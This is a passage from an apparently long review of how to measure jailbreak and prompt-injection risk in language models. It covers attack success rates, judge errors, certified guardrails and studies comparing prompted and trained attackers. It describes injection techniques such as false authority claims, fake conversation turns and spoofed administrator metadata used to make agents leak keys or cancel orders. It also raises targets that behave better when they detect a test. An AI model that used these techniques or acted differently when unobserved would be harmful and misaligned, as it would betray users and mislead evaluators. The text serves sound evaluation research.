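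Published figures can leave even the number of trials unclear. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a fixed refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of bad responses. Users receive responses, so they would want to know the failure rate per response, which nobody can calculate from the card.

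### Several attempts per case

If every case gives way to a single attempt with the same probability p, the earlier formula for repeated attempts becomes

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For two or more attempts, this formula always gives too high an answer when p is an average over cases that differ, as in the earlier example of two cases that always gave way and eight that never did. The curve flattens as p rises, so retries add little for the very vulnerable cases, while the nearly invulnerable ones still take many attempts to break.

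An evaluator has to repeat cases or attacks to find out how much they differ from one another. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times against a simulated application. Many attacks had success rates near zero, and others worked much more often. With a single run of each attack, they could have estimated the average success rate well enough, but could not have distinguished an attack that works every time from one that succeeded by chance. The individual rates are still imprecise, since an attack that failed all 50 times could have a true success rate of almost 6%. GPT-4o was also the attacker, the target and the judge, so a blind spot in that model could have affected all three roles.

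Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the differences between cases. They assume that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N, this gives

ASR@N ≈ 1 − C · N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share of cases that hold out now shrinks as a power of N, much more slowly than the equal-rate formula implies. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that they use in a simulation, the average success rate on one attempt is 9%. The equal-rate formula predicts that after 100 attempts virtually every case has given way. The beta model predicts 74%, and 89% after 1,000.

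Estimating a separate rate for each case and putting those rates into the formula errs in the other direction, by underestimating the risk. A case that survived 100 attempts gets a rate of zero and is treated as safe against any number of attempts, although by the rule of three its rate could still be as high as 3%. Feng and colleagues compared this method with their own on 159 harmful requests, using three attackers, two targets and two judges. When predicting ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request, the case-by-case method was off by 12 percentage points on average and theirs by 1.7.

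They also found that the ranking of attackers can change with the number of attempts allowed. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to letters and capitalisation did worse on the first attempt than a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, but did better by the fifteenth. An evaluator who stops after one attempt may therefore misjudge which attacker is more dangerous.

This method needs some successes to work with. If every attempt on every case fails, the best-fitting beta distribution puts all the probability at zero, and the model predicts that no attack will ever succeed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get around this by measuring how close each failed attempt came. They prompted a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training to write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each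 question, they computed the probability p that the target would produce a particular harmful answer, which can be tiny but is rarely exactly zero. They then converted it to a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to much larger numbers of questions. From tests of 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

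That is impressive for an extrapolation so far beyond the data, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for deciding whether to release a system. The efficient version also requires access to the probabilities the target assigns to words. The forecast covers only more questions from the same source. Jones and colleagues note that real adversaries may adjust their questions to the model's behaviour, but they did not test this.

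### How much a clean result should change a belief

An upper bound describes which rates the data leave open. Kaur instead compares two hypotheses about the target. Under H₁ the risk is elevated, with failure rate p_u, and under H₀ it is acceptable, with a lower rate p_s. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

Λ₀ = P(no failures | H₁) / P(no failures | H₀) = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds of H₁ by Λ₀ gives the odds after the test, so a Λ₀ of 1 means the test was uninformative. For 520 prompts, with rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, Λ₀ is 0.77. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely before the test should lower the probability of the elevated risk only from 50% to 44% after seeing zero harmful outputs.

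For larger failure rates, the same test is much more informative. The number of prompts needed to reduce the odds to a fraction τ of their earlier value is approximately

n ≈ −ln(τ) / [p_u(1 − r)]

where r = p_s/p_u. Kaur gives these sample sizes for r = 0.5, meaning that the acceptable rate is half the elevated one:

| Reduction in the odds of elevated risk | p_u = 1% | p_u = 0.1% | p_u = 0.01% |
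|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| By a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| By a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Which row applies depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the prior odds of elevated risk are O₀, Kaur's rule is to release only if Λ₀ is at most τ = 1/(L · O₀). With even prior odds and L = 100, τ is 0.01, so the bottom row applies.

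Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the most that a single result can shift belief within a given budget. It is the largest possible value of |log₂ Λ|, measured in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. For a fixed set of prompts, evidence of safety reaches the ceiling with a clean result at the largest n the budget allows. Recalculating or relabelling the same results can't raise the ceiling. Recording more about each response could, if a finer judge detects partial failures that the original judge ignored, because partial failures are more common than full ones.

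The ceiling implies a boundary rate, below which no affordable test can provide the evidence required:

p_min ≈ −ln(τ) / [N_max(1 − r)]

If an evaluator can run 100,000 independent prompts and wants only to halve the odds (r = 0.5), the boundary is a failure rate of about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer failures, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim to know which kinds of harm are that rare.

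Kaur's abstract also makes the more surprising claim that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a reproduced failure. For 520 prompts and r = 0.5, the two are equally informative at a failure rate of 0.133%. At 1%, a clean result provides 3.8 bits of evidence and a single failure provides 2.8, but both favour the safer hypothesis, because the two hypotheses predict about 5 and 2.6 failures. A clean result outweighs a failure that counts against the target only at rates between 0.133% and about 0.27%. The comparison also concerns only how often the target fails, so a single reproduced leak still refutes a claim that it never fails.

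**Discrimination.** The same formula applies to attackers that adapt. Let q₁ be the probability that the whole testing procedure breaks a target with elevated risk, and q₀ the probability that it breaks an acceptable one. A clean result from one run carries

κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]| bits

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one failed campaign carries 3.17 bits, about as much as 4,400 prompts from the fixed list in the 0.77 example. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, it carries only 0.58 bits, because the attacker usually succeeds against both kinds of target and its failures are mostly chance. Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the formula and says they are not estimates for any real procedure, so they do not show that adaptive campaigns are thousands of times as informative as fixed lists.

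Weak attackers have low discrimination for another reason. They are expected to fail whether the target is vulnerable or sound. If a prompted attacker breaks 10% of vulnerable targets and 1% of sound ones, a clean campaign provides 0.14 bits of evidence, and it would take 23 such campaigns to match the strong one. This low discrimination is the main statistical objection to a clean result from an attacker of unknown skill, and a larger n only helps if q₁ is clearly above q₀.

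An evaluator can estimate q₁ with a positive control, a target known to have the fault. For the office assistant, this could be a copy with a deliberately weakened filter. If the attacker can't break that copy, its failure to break the real assistant is very weak evidence of robustness. Kaur says that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report how often their attackers succeed against them. The control also has to be about as hard to break as a realistic vulnerable target, because removing every defence would give a high q₁ that is a poor guide to subtler faults. If the real target detects the test and behaves better, the control will overestimate q₁.

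In an adaptive campaign, each message depends on the earlier ones, so Kaur counts a campaign with a hundred messages as one trial. Another independent trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared memory. Kaur then raises the likelihood ratio to the power of the number of campaigns. Five clean campaigns at rates of 0.9 and 0.1 give 15.85 bits, which is a factor of about 59,000 in the odds.

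Changing the random seed may not make campaigns independent enough for this. Suppose 90% of vulnerable targets have a fault that this attacker always finds, and the other 10% have a fault that it never finds. Suppose it also breaks the same 10% of acceptable targets every time and never breaks the others. The average rates are still 0.9 and 0.1, and the first clean campaign still provides 3.17 bits of evidence. Further campaigns add nothing, because any target that survived the first would survive them all. Five clean campaigns would then change the odds by a factor of 9, rather than the 59,000 given by the formula.

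Real attackers presumably fall between these extremes. Prompted attackers often return to the same few styles, so repeated runs of one attacker model probably provide much less evidence than the formula implies. Repeating the test with a different attacker is better, as long as the two have different blind spots.

Kaur acknowledges that adaptive attackers might find rare failures with fewer trials than these limits suggest, and considers this the most important open question about the results. Adaptive search does not draw prompts at random, so the limits for fixed lists need not apply to it. Kaur suspects that the limits may get tighter if the target detects tests and adopts a single policy for all of them. Every result would then depend on that policy, so more testing would reveal little about what the target does when it believes nobody is testing it.

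### When two success rates can be compared

Developers often use success rates to compare two systems, or one system before and after a change. This usually takes more data than bounding a single rate. Kaur estimates that a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 3,700 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's prompts, the chance of detecting that drop is 23%.

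More data won't help if the two rates measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are sufficient for a meaningful comparison. The first is conceptual coherence: the underlying quantities must be comparable. They define each quantity with a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts: a criterion for success, a distribution of attack goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The quantity also depends on how the evaluator combines several attempts on one goal, so comparing the best of 392 replies with a single reply fails this condition, however many goals the evaluator tests. They liken such a comparison to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for the new drug and three-year survival for the old one.

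Comparing many replies with one can also produce a false explanation of why an attack works. The study that compared 392 replies with one also claimed that certain sampling settings make a model more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 replies per request under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20%, except at the most random settings, while the rate for the best of 49 rose with randomness. More random sampling made some requests less likely to succeed but gave others a small chance where they had had almost none, and those small chances added up over 49 attempts.

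The other condition is measurement validity, which means that the reported rates must accurately measure the quantities they stand for. They may not if the test requests are unsuitable. One large comparison of jailbreaks reported success rates above 80% for political requests that OpenAI's policy supposedly prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases, and two requests that the policy clearly allowed. Another category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers such requests looks unsafe on this measure even if it follows its rules perfectly.

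The conditions are hard to meet. Chouldechova and colleagues do not apply them to red-teaming that only looks for examples of failure, which does not need a success rate.

### Errors by the judge

A judge can also make rates invalid. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of failed attacks that it correctly marks as failures. If the true success rate is a, the judge will on average report

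measured rate = Se · a + (1 − Sp)(1 − a)

Solving for a gives the correction:

a = (measured rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) includes an audit of its judge against human labels, which counted 29.7% of responses as real successes. The judge missed successes amounting to 0.7% of all responses and wrongly flagged another 25.9% as successes, so it reported a rate of about 55%. Its sensitivity was therefore 98% and its specificity 63%. If it had the same error rates on another target and reported 40%, the corrected rate would be (0.40 + 0.63 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.63 − 1), or about 5%. A target that resisted every attack would still get a measured success rate of 37%.

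The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new target, which is often false. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target and attack method.

Recent audits disagree about how bad model judges are. The most pessimistic, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), used 6,642 human labels of responses from four open models under five kinds of attack, and found that four judges did only slightly better than chance on average. But people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The researchers also balanced real successes and false alarms for the main analysis. Performance near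 chance on these harder cases does not mean that half of a judge's verdicts in a normal test are wrong.

Mu (2026) tested six judging methods on two sets of human-labelled responses in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* and got better results. The best method, JADES, which splits a harmful request into parts and scores each one, was right 92% of the time on the first set and 95% on the second. It counted 6% and 4% of the failed attacks as successes. The second set contained no refusals, which are easy to judge, so the favourable result does not depend entirely on easy cases. A simpler method that asks a model for one overall verdict was right 86% of the time on the second set, but more than a third of the successes it reported were false. Both sets are fairly small and use older target models, and each came from a team that had also designed one of the six methods.

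Judging actions may be easier than judging prose. In *SynChain* (2026), which tests attacks on agents that operate computers, a model judged records of the agents' actions. Its verdicts matched people's in 96 of 100 cases, and all four errors were false alarms.

False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and the errors are independent, a target that never fails will appear to fail in 63% of cases after 100 attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that Best-of-N benefited disproportionately from such errors. The paper suggests multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are real successes. This corrects for false alarms but not for missed attacks.

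A judge that flags nothing has raised no false alarms, but it may have missed successful attacks. If it detects a share Se of them, the upper bound on the failure rate after n attempts becomes about 3/(Se · n). PAIR's judge missed 47% of jailbreaks, so a clean result from it on 300 attempts is consistent with a failure rate of almost 2%.

Evaluators often have people check the responses that a judge has flagged, but this can't reveal attacks the judge missed. They would also need to check a random sample of the unflagged responses. By the rule of three, which applies here too, finding no missed attacks in a sample of 300 is still consistent with misses in up to about 1% of the rest. A program that checks whether the office assistant sent the budget file avoids most of this problem.

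### What a certificate adds

A statistical certificate is a claim about a failure rate together with a proven limit on the chance that the claim is wrong. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) certifies guardrails, which are filters that block suspicious inputs or outputs. The guardrail is a language model whose system prompt specifies what to block. The user chooses the highest acceptable share of missed attacks, and the method looks for a prompt that keeps the share below that level while blocking as little harmless material as possible.

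Their simpler procedure writes 20 candidate prompts and tests each on labelled attacks that were not used to write them. It then uses the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate an upper bound on the share of attacks each prompt misses. This method gives the same answer as the zero-failure formula when there are no misses, and also works when there are some. Testing 20 candidates gives 20 chances for a bad prompt to look good by luck, so the procedure allows each candidate only a 0.5% chance of error to keep the overall chance at 10%. Showing that a prompt with no misses has a missed-attack rate of at most 10% then takes 51 attacks, instead of the 22 needed for a single prompt chosen in advance. Informal red-teaming often skips this adjustment, for instance when a developer tries several system prompts and reports the test result of the best one.

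A second procedure writes new prompts based on how earlier ones performed. This would normally invalidate the test, because the search could gradually overfit to the test data. Jawad and colleagues limit the information the search gets from each look at the data and stop it once it has used up a fixed allowance.

On prompt injection, the simpler procedure found a certifiable prompt in 8 of 12 settings and the adaptive one in all 12. Every certified prompt's missed-attack rate on fresh data stayed within its limit of 10%, 20% or 30%. Those limits are lenient for an assistant with access to confidential files. Stricter limits could also block more harmless inputs. On a set of indirect injections, the adaptive procedure's prompt for GPT-4o mini let through 86% of harmless inputs at the 30% limit but only 58% at the 10% limit.

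The certificate assumes that future attacks are drawn independently from the same distribution as the labelled ones. It doesn't cover a change in the mix of attacks, an adaptive attacker, or repeated queries. Even if the attacker doesn't adapt, a guardrail that misses 10% of attacks could satisfy its certificate and still let through at least one of 100 independent attempts almost every time.

Jawad and colleagues tested repeated queries separately, giving the attacker up to 100 tries per case. The adaptive procedure's prompt with the 10% certificate failed in at most 7% of cases, while two prompts from ordinary optimisers, which had no certificate, failed in about 80%. They present the 7% as a diagnostic, which the guarantee does not cover. It also comes from a Best-of-N attack, so it is weak evidence of how the prompt would fare against an attacker who rewrites each email after seeing how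 the last one did.

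## Experiments that change only the attacker

When red-teaming finds no failures, the result puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for the attacker that was tested. To find out how much a better attacker would change the result, researchers can keep the target fixed and either replace the attacker or give it more attempts, more feedback or training.

### Fifteen rounds against a fresh target

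Jain and colleagues built 21 scenarios in which a target model has a task and an attacker controls one piece of its input. In one, the target is a coding assistant whose context contains a previous user's password. In another, the target decides whether a conference should accept a paper, and the attacker writes the authors' reply to the reviewers. A program checks the output for a forbidden result, such as the password or an acceptance. The targets have no real tools, so a successful attack produces the wrong text but doesn't send or delete anything.

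Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and target. Five battles for each scenario and pair of models made 945 in total. A battle lasts up to 15 rounds and ends at the first success. Only the attacker remembers the earlier rounds, including the target's replies. Counting only successes up to a given round gives these rates:

| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 as target | GPT-5.4 as target | Gemini 2.5 Pro as target |
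|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

With a single round, the researchers would have recorded 3 successes in 945 battles and might have called all three models robust. The rates were still rising at round 15, so the bottom row isn't an upper limit. But the top row is low partly because the researchers revised their scenarios to let attacks emerge over several rounds. The table therefore shows that a single attempt can miss nearly all the attacks that would succeed with more rounds, but it doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere.

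Extra rounds give the attacker both more attempts and more information. To separate these effects, Jain and colleagues ran three of the scenarios with and without the attacker's history, allowing 15 attempts in both cases. The attacker won 13 of 36 battles with its history and none without it. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the target approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but a difference of 11 to 0 would still be very unlikely by chance.

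Not every attacker made good use of the feedback. With history, Opus won 11 of its 18 battles, while GPT-5.4 won only 2 of 18. The attacker without history also couldn't see its own earlier messages, so it may have written much the same thing fifteen times. Some of the benefit of history may therefore have come from avoiding repetition rather than from learning about the target.

All of these attackers were prompted, so the gain came from extra rounds and feedback, not from training.

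### What the target remembers

Resetting the target each round is realistic for a stranger who sends repeated emails to an office assistant that handles each one separately, but unrealistic for one long conversation, because there the target can see what the attacker has already tried.

Jain and colleagues tested the effect of target memory with Opus as the attacker, using three scenarios and all three targets. With its instructions unchanged, Opus won 57.4% of battles (31 of 54) against targets that started afresh and 31.5% (17 of 54) against targets that remembered. Memory seems to have protected the targets, but 12 of the 14 lost successes came from one scenario, in which the target extracts action items from a meeting transcript. Successes fell only from 13 to 11 in the password scenario and stayed at 5 in the paper scenario.

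The attacker's instructions described separate sessions, which was wrong for the targets with memory. When those instructions were replaced with ones for a continuing conversation, the success rate fell further, to 14.8%. This doesn't show that long conversations are safe. Crescendo works by building on what the target has already written, and the new instructions may have been too generic to exploit that weakness well.

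The researchers also gave the attacker the instructions for a continuing conversation when the target was starting a new one. The attacker then succeeded in 2 of 54 battles (3.7%), compared with 57.4% with the correct instructions. The attacking model and the targets were the same in both conditions. An evaluator who describes the set-up wrongly in the attacker's prompt can therefore record almost no successful attacks on a vulnerable target.

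### The choice of attacking model

Across all the battles Jain and colleagues ran, Opus succeeded as an attacker 16.8% of the time, Gemini 12.1% and GPT-5.4 5.4%. The differences were much larger on single scenarios. In a follow-up with 20 battles per pair of models, the target was a Gemini agent that decides on the conference paper. GPT-5.4 won none of its battles against it, Opus won 11, and Gemini, attacking a copy of itself, won 15. A tester who had only GPT-5.4 as an attacker would have calculated an upper bound of 14% on the target's chance of losing a battle. That bound would have been correct for attacks by GPT-5.4 but far too low for attacks by Opus or Gemini.

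GPT-5.4 was the weakest attacker overall but the best in some scenarios. In one where the target runs a shop in a game, GPT-5.4 won 8 of 15 battles and Opus won none.

This is a good argument for using several attackers, but the main figure Jain and colleagues give for it is weaker than it sounds. Pooling the three attackers produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker. But pooling also tripled the number of battles, and the count treated any two inputs as distinct unless they were identical, so the pooled total was simply the sum of the three. Running the best attacker three times as often might have produced more. A more useful measure is the number of combinations of scenario and target that were broken, which was 24 of 63 for Opus alone and 28 for all three attackers together. Two of the four additional combinations involved the game shop scenario.

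Some of the variation between attackers comes from general ability. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets, using PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and one other prompted method. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam covering many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. For each target t, they fitted

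logit(ASR) ≈ a_t + b_t · δ, where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

and δ is the attacker's exam score minus the target's, on the same logit scale. The constants a_t and b_t describe how vulnerable the target is and how strongly the gap affects it. The resulting curve is S-shaped. Across targets, success declined gradually as the target's score approached that of the strongest attacker, and dropped quickly once it was higher.

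An evaluator who saves money by having a small model attack a frontier agent should therefore expect few successes whether or not the agent is robust. The effect of the capability gap may be overstated, because more capable targets also tend to be newer and to have had more safety training. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, which suggests that safety training has a large effect of its own. The experiments also used chatbots from 2025 and earlier, not agents.

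Panfilov and colleagues also fine-tuned their attackers not to refuse, so an ordinary model that is only prompted to attack may do worse than expected from its exam score.

The prompts and code around an attacker model also affect how often its attacks succeed. Jain and colleagues ran a competition in which every entrant had to use the same small open model, gpt-oss-20b, both to attack and to defend. Entrants wrote the prompts and the software that managed the model's memory and output. Success rates still differed by 23.3 percentage points between the weakest and strongest attackers. This gap is wider than the one between the three frontier models, but the comparison is rough because the tests differed.

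### Replayed attacks and live ones

An evaluator can save a successful attack and replay it against other targets. Jain and colleagues replayed the message sequences from 62 successful battles three times against each of the three targets. The replays succeeded in 67.2% of trials against the model that the attack had originally beaten and in 11.8% of trials against the other two.

Even against the same model, an attack known to work failed a third of the time, because models sample their replies. Most attacks failed against other models because they had been developed around one target's responses. Attacks also transferred much more often from GPT-5.4 to Gemini (26 of 36 trials) than from Gemini to GPT-5.4 (6 of 114). The first figure is imprecise because it rests on only 12 original battles.

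Most of last year's successful attacks will probably fail when a developer replays them on a new model, even if a live attacker could break the new model just as easily as the old one. Replay is still a good way to check whether a known fault has returned, but a low success rate is only weak evidence that the new model is harder to attack in general.

### An attacker trained against its targets

Most of the attackers so far were prompted. *GPT-Red* describes OpenAI's attacker of the same name, which learned to attack through self-play, in which an attacker and its targets train against each other.

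Each training example starts with an ordinary agent task, such as searching the web or repairing code. The training software chooses a target model and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as one search result. It also gives the attacker a goal, for instance to make the target send out a secret key. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the target through a tool, reads what the target did, and revises. It often also has access to the probabilities that the target assigned to its words, which real attackers rarely have. When it stops revising or runs out of time, it submits one final attack.

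The software then checks whether the attack is valid, inserts it into the task and lets the target continue. The attacker earns a reward if the target carries out the goal. The target earns a reward if it both resists the attack and completes the user's task, so it can't earn this reward by refusing to do anything. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

The validity checks are needed because an attacker trained on rewards will exploit loopholes if it can. It might edit a part of the task that no outsider could reach, and learn nothing about real injections. Its changes must therefore stay within a single tool result or a few unprivileged files, and sometimes match a set format or length. In the jailbreak tasks, the checks also reject a message that only asks for a translation of forbidden material it already contains, since the reply would give the user little new information.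 Programs and judging models enforce these rules, and an invalid attack receives no reward.

In early experiments with one target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI then trained the attacker, GPT-Red, against many targets, particularly ones that were robust in different ways, so that it had to search for each target's weaknesses. This training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models.

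Because GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, comparing it with a prompted GPT-5.5 shows roughly what the training added. OpenAI compared them on scenarios from a 2025 public contest in injecting instructions into agents, using GPT-5.1 as the target. When GPT-5.5 had to write an attack without access to the target, it did about as well as the human contestants. It did considerably better when it could query the target and revise the attack. GPT-Red did best, succeeding more often than GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries, and it also tended to make more queries.

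A strong model prompted once can therefore match people on some tests, whereas the first round in the study by Jain and colleagues had a near-zero success rate. How well a single attempt performs depends on the scenarios and the target. The comparison with people also covers only scenarios that the contest organisers had already designed. OpenAI points out that people may think of new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

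The clearest evidence of a limit to prompting comes from ten tasks in which the attacker had to get a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini to leak data. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each made three complete runs with the same software, and both could carry lessons between tasks and choose which to attempt. They progressed at a similar rate on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding new successes. OpenAI plotted progress against the amount of text each attacker had used, so a smaller budget does not explain why GPT-5.5 fell behind.

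The result covers only ten tasks and doesn't show why GPT-5.5 stalled. GPT-5.5 is a production model, and its safety training, rather than a lack of skill, might explain some of the difference. Fine-tuning it only to remove refusals, as Panfilov and colleagues did with their attackers, would help distinguish these explanations.

GPT-Red also succeeded against a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, including cancelling another customer's order. One of its attacks used false metadata to pose as a trusted administrator. This shows that GPT-Red's skill carries over to a real system. It does not show that the training was necessary, because OpenAI did not report a prompted attacker's results on the same machine.

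### The results for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6. *GPT-Red* reports that the attacker then had a success rate below 4% against GPT-5.6 when run live on the contest scenarios, lower than against any earlier model in the comparison.

That is a real improvement against a strong attacker, but GPT-5.6 had an unusual advantage. It had trained on attacks written by GPT-Red and its predecessors, whereas GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5 and could adjust to GPT-5.6 only during the test. A harder test would train GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 or use an unrelated attacker.

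The figure is also an average over attempts. If GPT-Red had a 3% chance on every attempt and the attempts were independent, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 46% of the time. But the test left out the filters and other protections that surround the model in real products, so the rate against a finished product could be lower.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of certain sets of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also tested the model on whole datasets, and on all of agentic coding, after keeping them out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. Labelling errors and ambiguous cases keep any model from reaching 100%, but they seem unlikely to account for a shortfall of up to half. These results are a better guide than the 4% figure to how well the model resists unfamiliar attacks.

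GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack that OpenAI replayed from the contest, after a person corrected one misgraded case. These attacks were fixed and had been written for other models, and the replay experiment showed that most such attacks may fail on a new model whether or not it is robust. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1, but these attacks also came from a fixed collection, and GPT-Red was known to produce attacks of this kind.

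OpenAI built the attacker (GPT-Red), the target and most of the tests, and it chose what to hold out. As the developer, it has a strong interest in a good result. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and OpenAI does report the less flattering ones. But tests that rely on GPT-Red would not reveal a blind spot shared by the attacker and the target.

### Breaking a target often and breaking it in many ways

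Damianakis and Psounis (2026) knew of no public code for GPT-Red, so *AUTOPI* compared attackers that other researchers can run. One was a 4-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to inject instructions. Their own system, AutoPI, prompts Qwen3.6-35B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. The target was the same Qwen model, acting as an agent in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks.

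Training more than made up for the small size of the trained attacker. With equal compute, including an estimate of the compute used for training, it broke 84.1% of scenarios, while the best version of AutoPI broke 68.2%. The trained attacker used 41 attempts per scenario, and AutoPI used up to 601.

The advantage disappeared against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more robust target. A fixed template succeeded in 4 of 97 scenarios, the trained attacker in 5 and AutoPI in 6. The paper's abstract describes AutoPI's success rate here as 20% to 50% higher than its rivals', which is a difference of one or two scenarios.

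The study's measure of coverage is its more original part. Damianakis and Psounis divide injections into 34 techniques by how the text is constructed, such as claiming authority, switching language or inventing a story. An attacker covers a technique if at least one of its successful attacks uses it. AutoPI's broad version has the model write an attack for each of 132 finer variants, then use a judge's diagnosis to revise the ones that fail. Its narrow version uses all its attempts to revise one good template.

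| Attacker | Scenarios broken at equal compute | Techniques covered, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Small trained model | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, narrow | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies beforehand | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, broad | 42.9% | 31 |

The attacker that broke the most scenarios used a narrow set of methods. More than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. A developer who trained the target only on those attacks might teach it to resist claims of authority and little else. Both versions of AutoPI use the same prompted model, so the difference between them comes from how they allocate their attempts.

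Damianakis and Psounis also wrote the classification, which suits a system built to work through it. Coverage rises with the number of successes, too. When they compared 98 successes from each attacker, the broad version averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and the trained model 16.5. On a second benchmark with only 41 scenarios, the rivals covered more techniques than AutoPI at equal sample sizes. The evidence that success and coverage can diverge is stronger than the evidence that AutoPI covers far more techniques than its rivals.

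A result from Google DeepMind shows why a robustness claim depends on how well the attacker covers the possible techniques. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker had to use a single technique, inserting fake turns of conversation, that share fell to 36%. The general attacker was free to use that technique but evidently did not explore it thoroughly.

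### How much of the shortfall comes from prompting

To measure how much each cause contributes to the shortfall, an experiment would have to keep the target fixed and vary the attacker's budget, feedback, model and training. Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues come closest in *SIRAJ* (2025). They generated test cases for simulated agents with tools such as email and banking, and gave each attacker three attempts. The table shows the share of cases that the agent at first handled safely but the attacker then turned into failures. R1 is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen has 8 billion.

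| Attacker | GPT-5 mini as target | GPT-5 as target | o4-mini as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, without reasoning | 20.7% | 17.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 25.9% | 25.5% | 36.8% |
| Qwen, told to reason in four set steps | 30.6% | 37.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen, trained on R1's successes and then by reinforcement learning | 49.7% | 54.3% | 64.3% |
| R1, three independent attempts | 34.2% | 45.7% | 37.6% |
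| R1, shown its own failed attempts | 37.8% | 47.3% | 49.6% |
| R1, also shown what the agent did | 45.6% | 52.2% | 55.8% |
| R1, also told to reason in four set steps | 50.3% | 54.3% | 64.3% |

The four steps are to understand the test case, work out why earlier attempts failed, choose strategies, and plan how to apply them. Showing R1 its own failures added about 6 points on average, and showing it the agent's actions added another 6. Both kinds of history therefore helped, which Jain and colleagues' experiment could not show. The effect is much smaller than their increase from 0 to 13 successes, perhaps because R1's independent attempts already worked fairly often and it had only three attempts.

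The attacking model made a larger difference. With full feedback and no set steps, R1 was about 22 points ahead of Qwen. Training raised Qwen's result by about 20 points when the four steps were kept the same, which brought it level with the best-prompted R1. Training mostly made up for Qwen's small size here, even against GPT-5, a far more capable target. The capability gap that Panfilov and colleagues measured is therefore not a fixed limit on what a small attacker can do. However, the trained Qwen fell behind R1 on agents whose tools were all new to Qwen.

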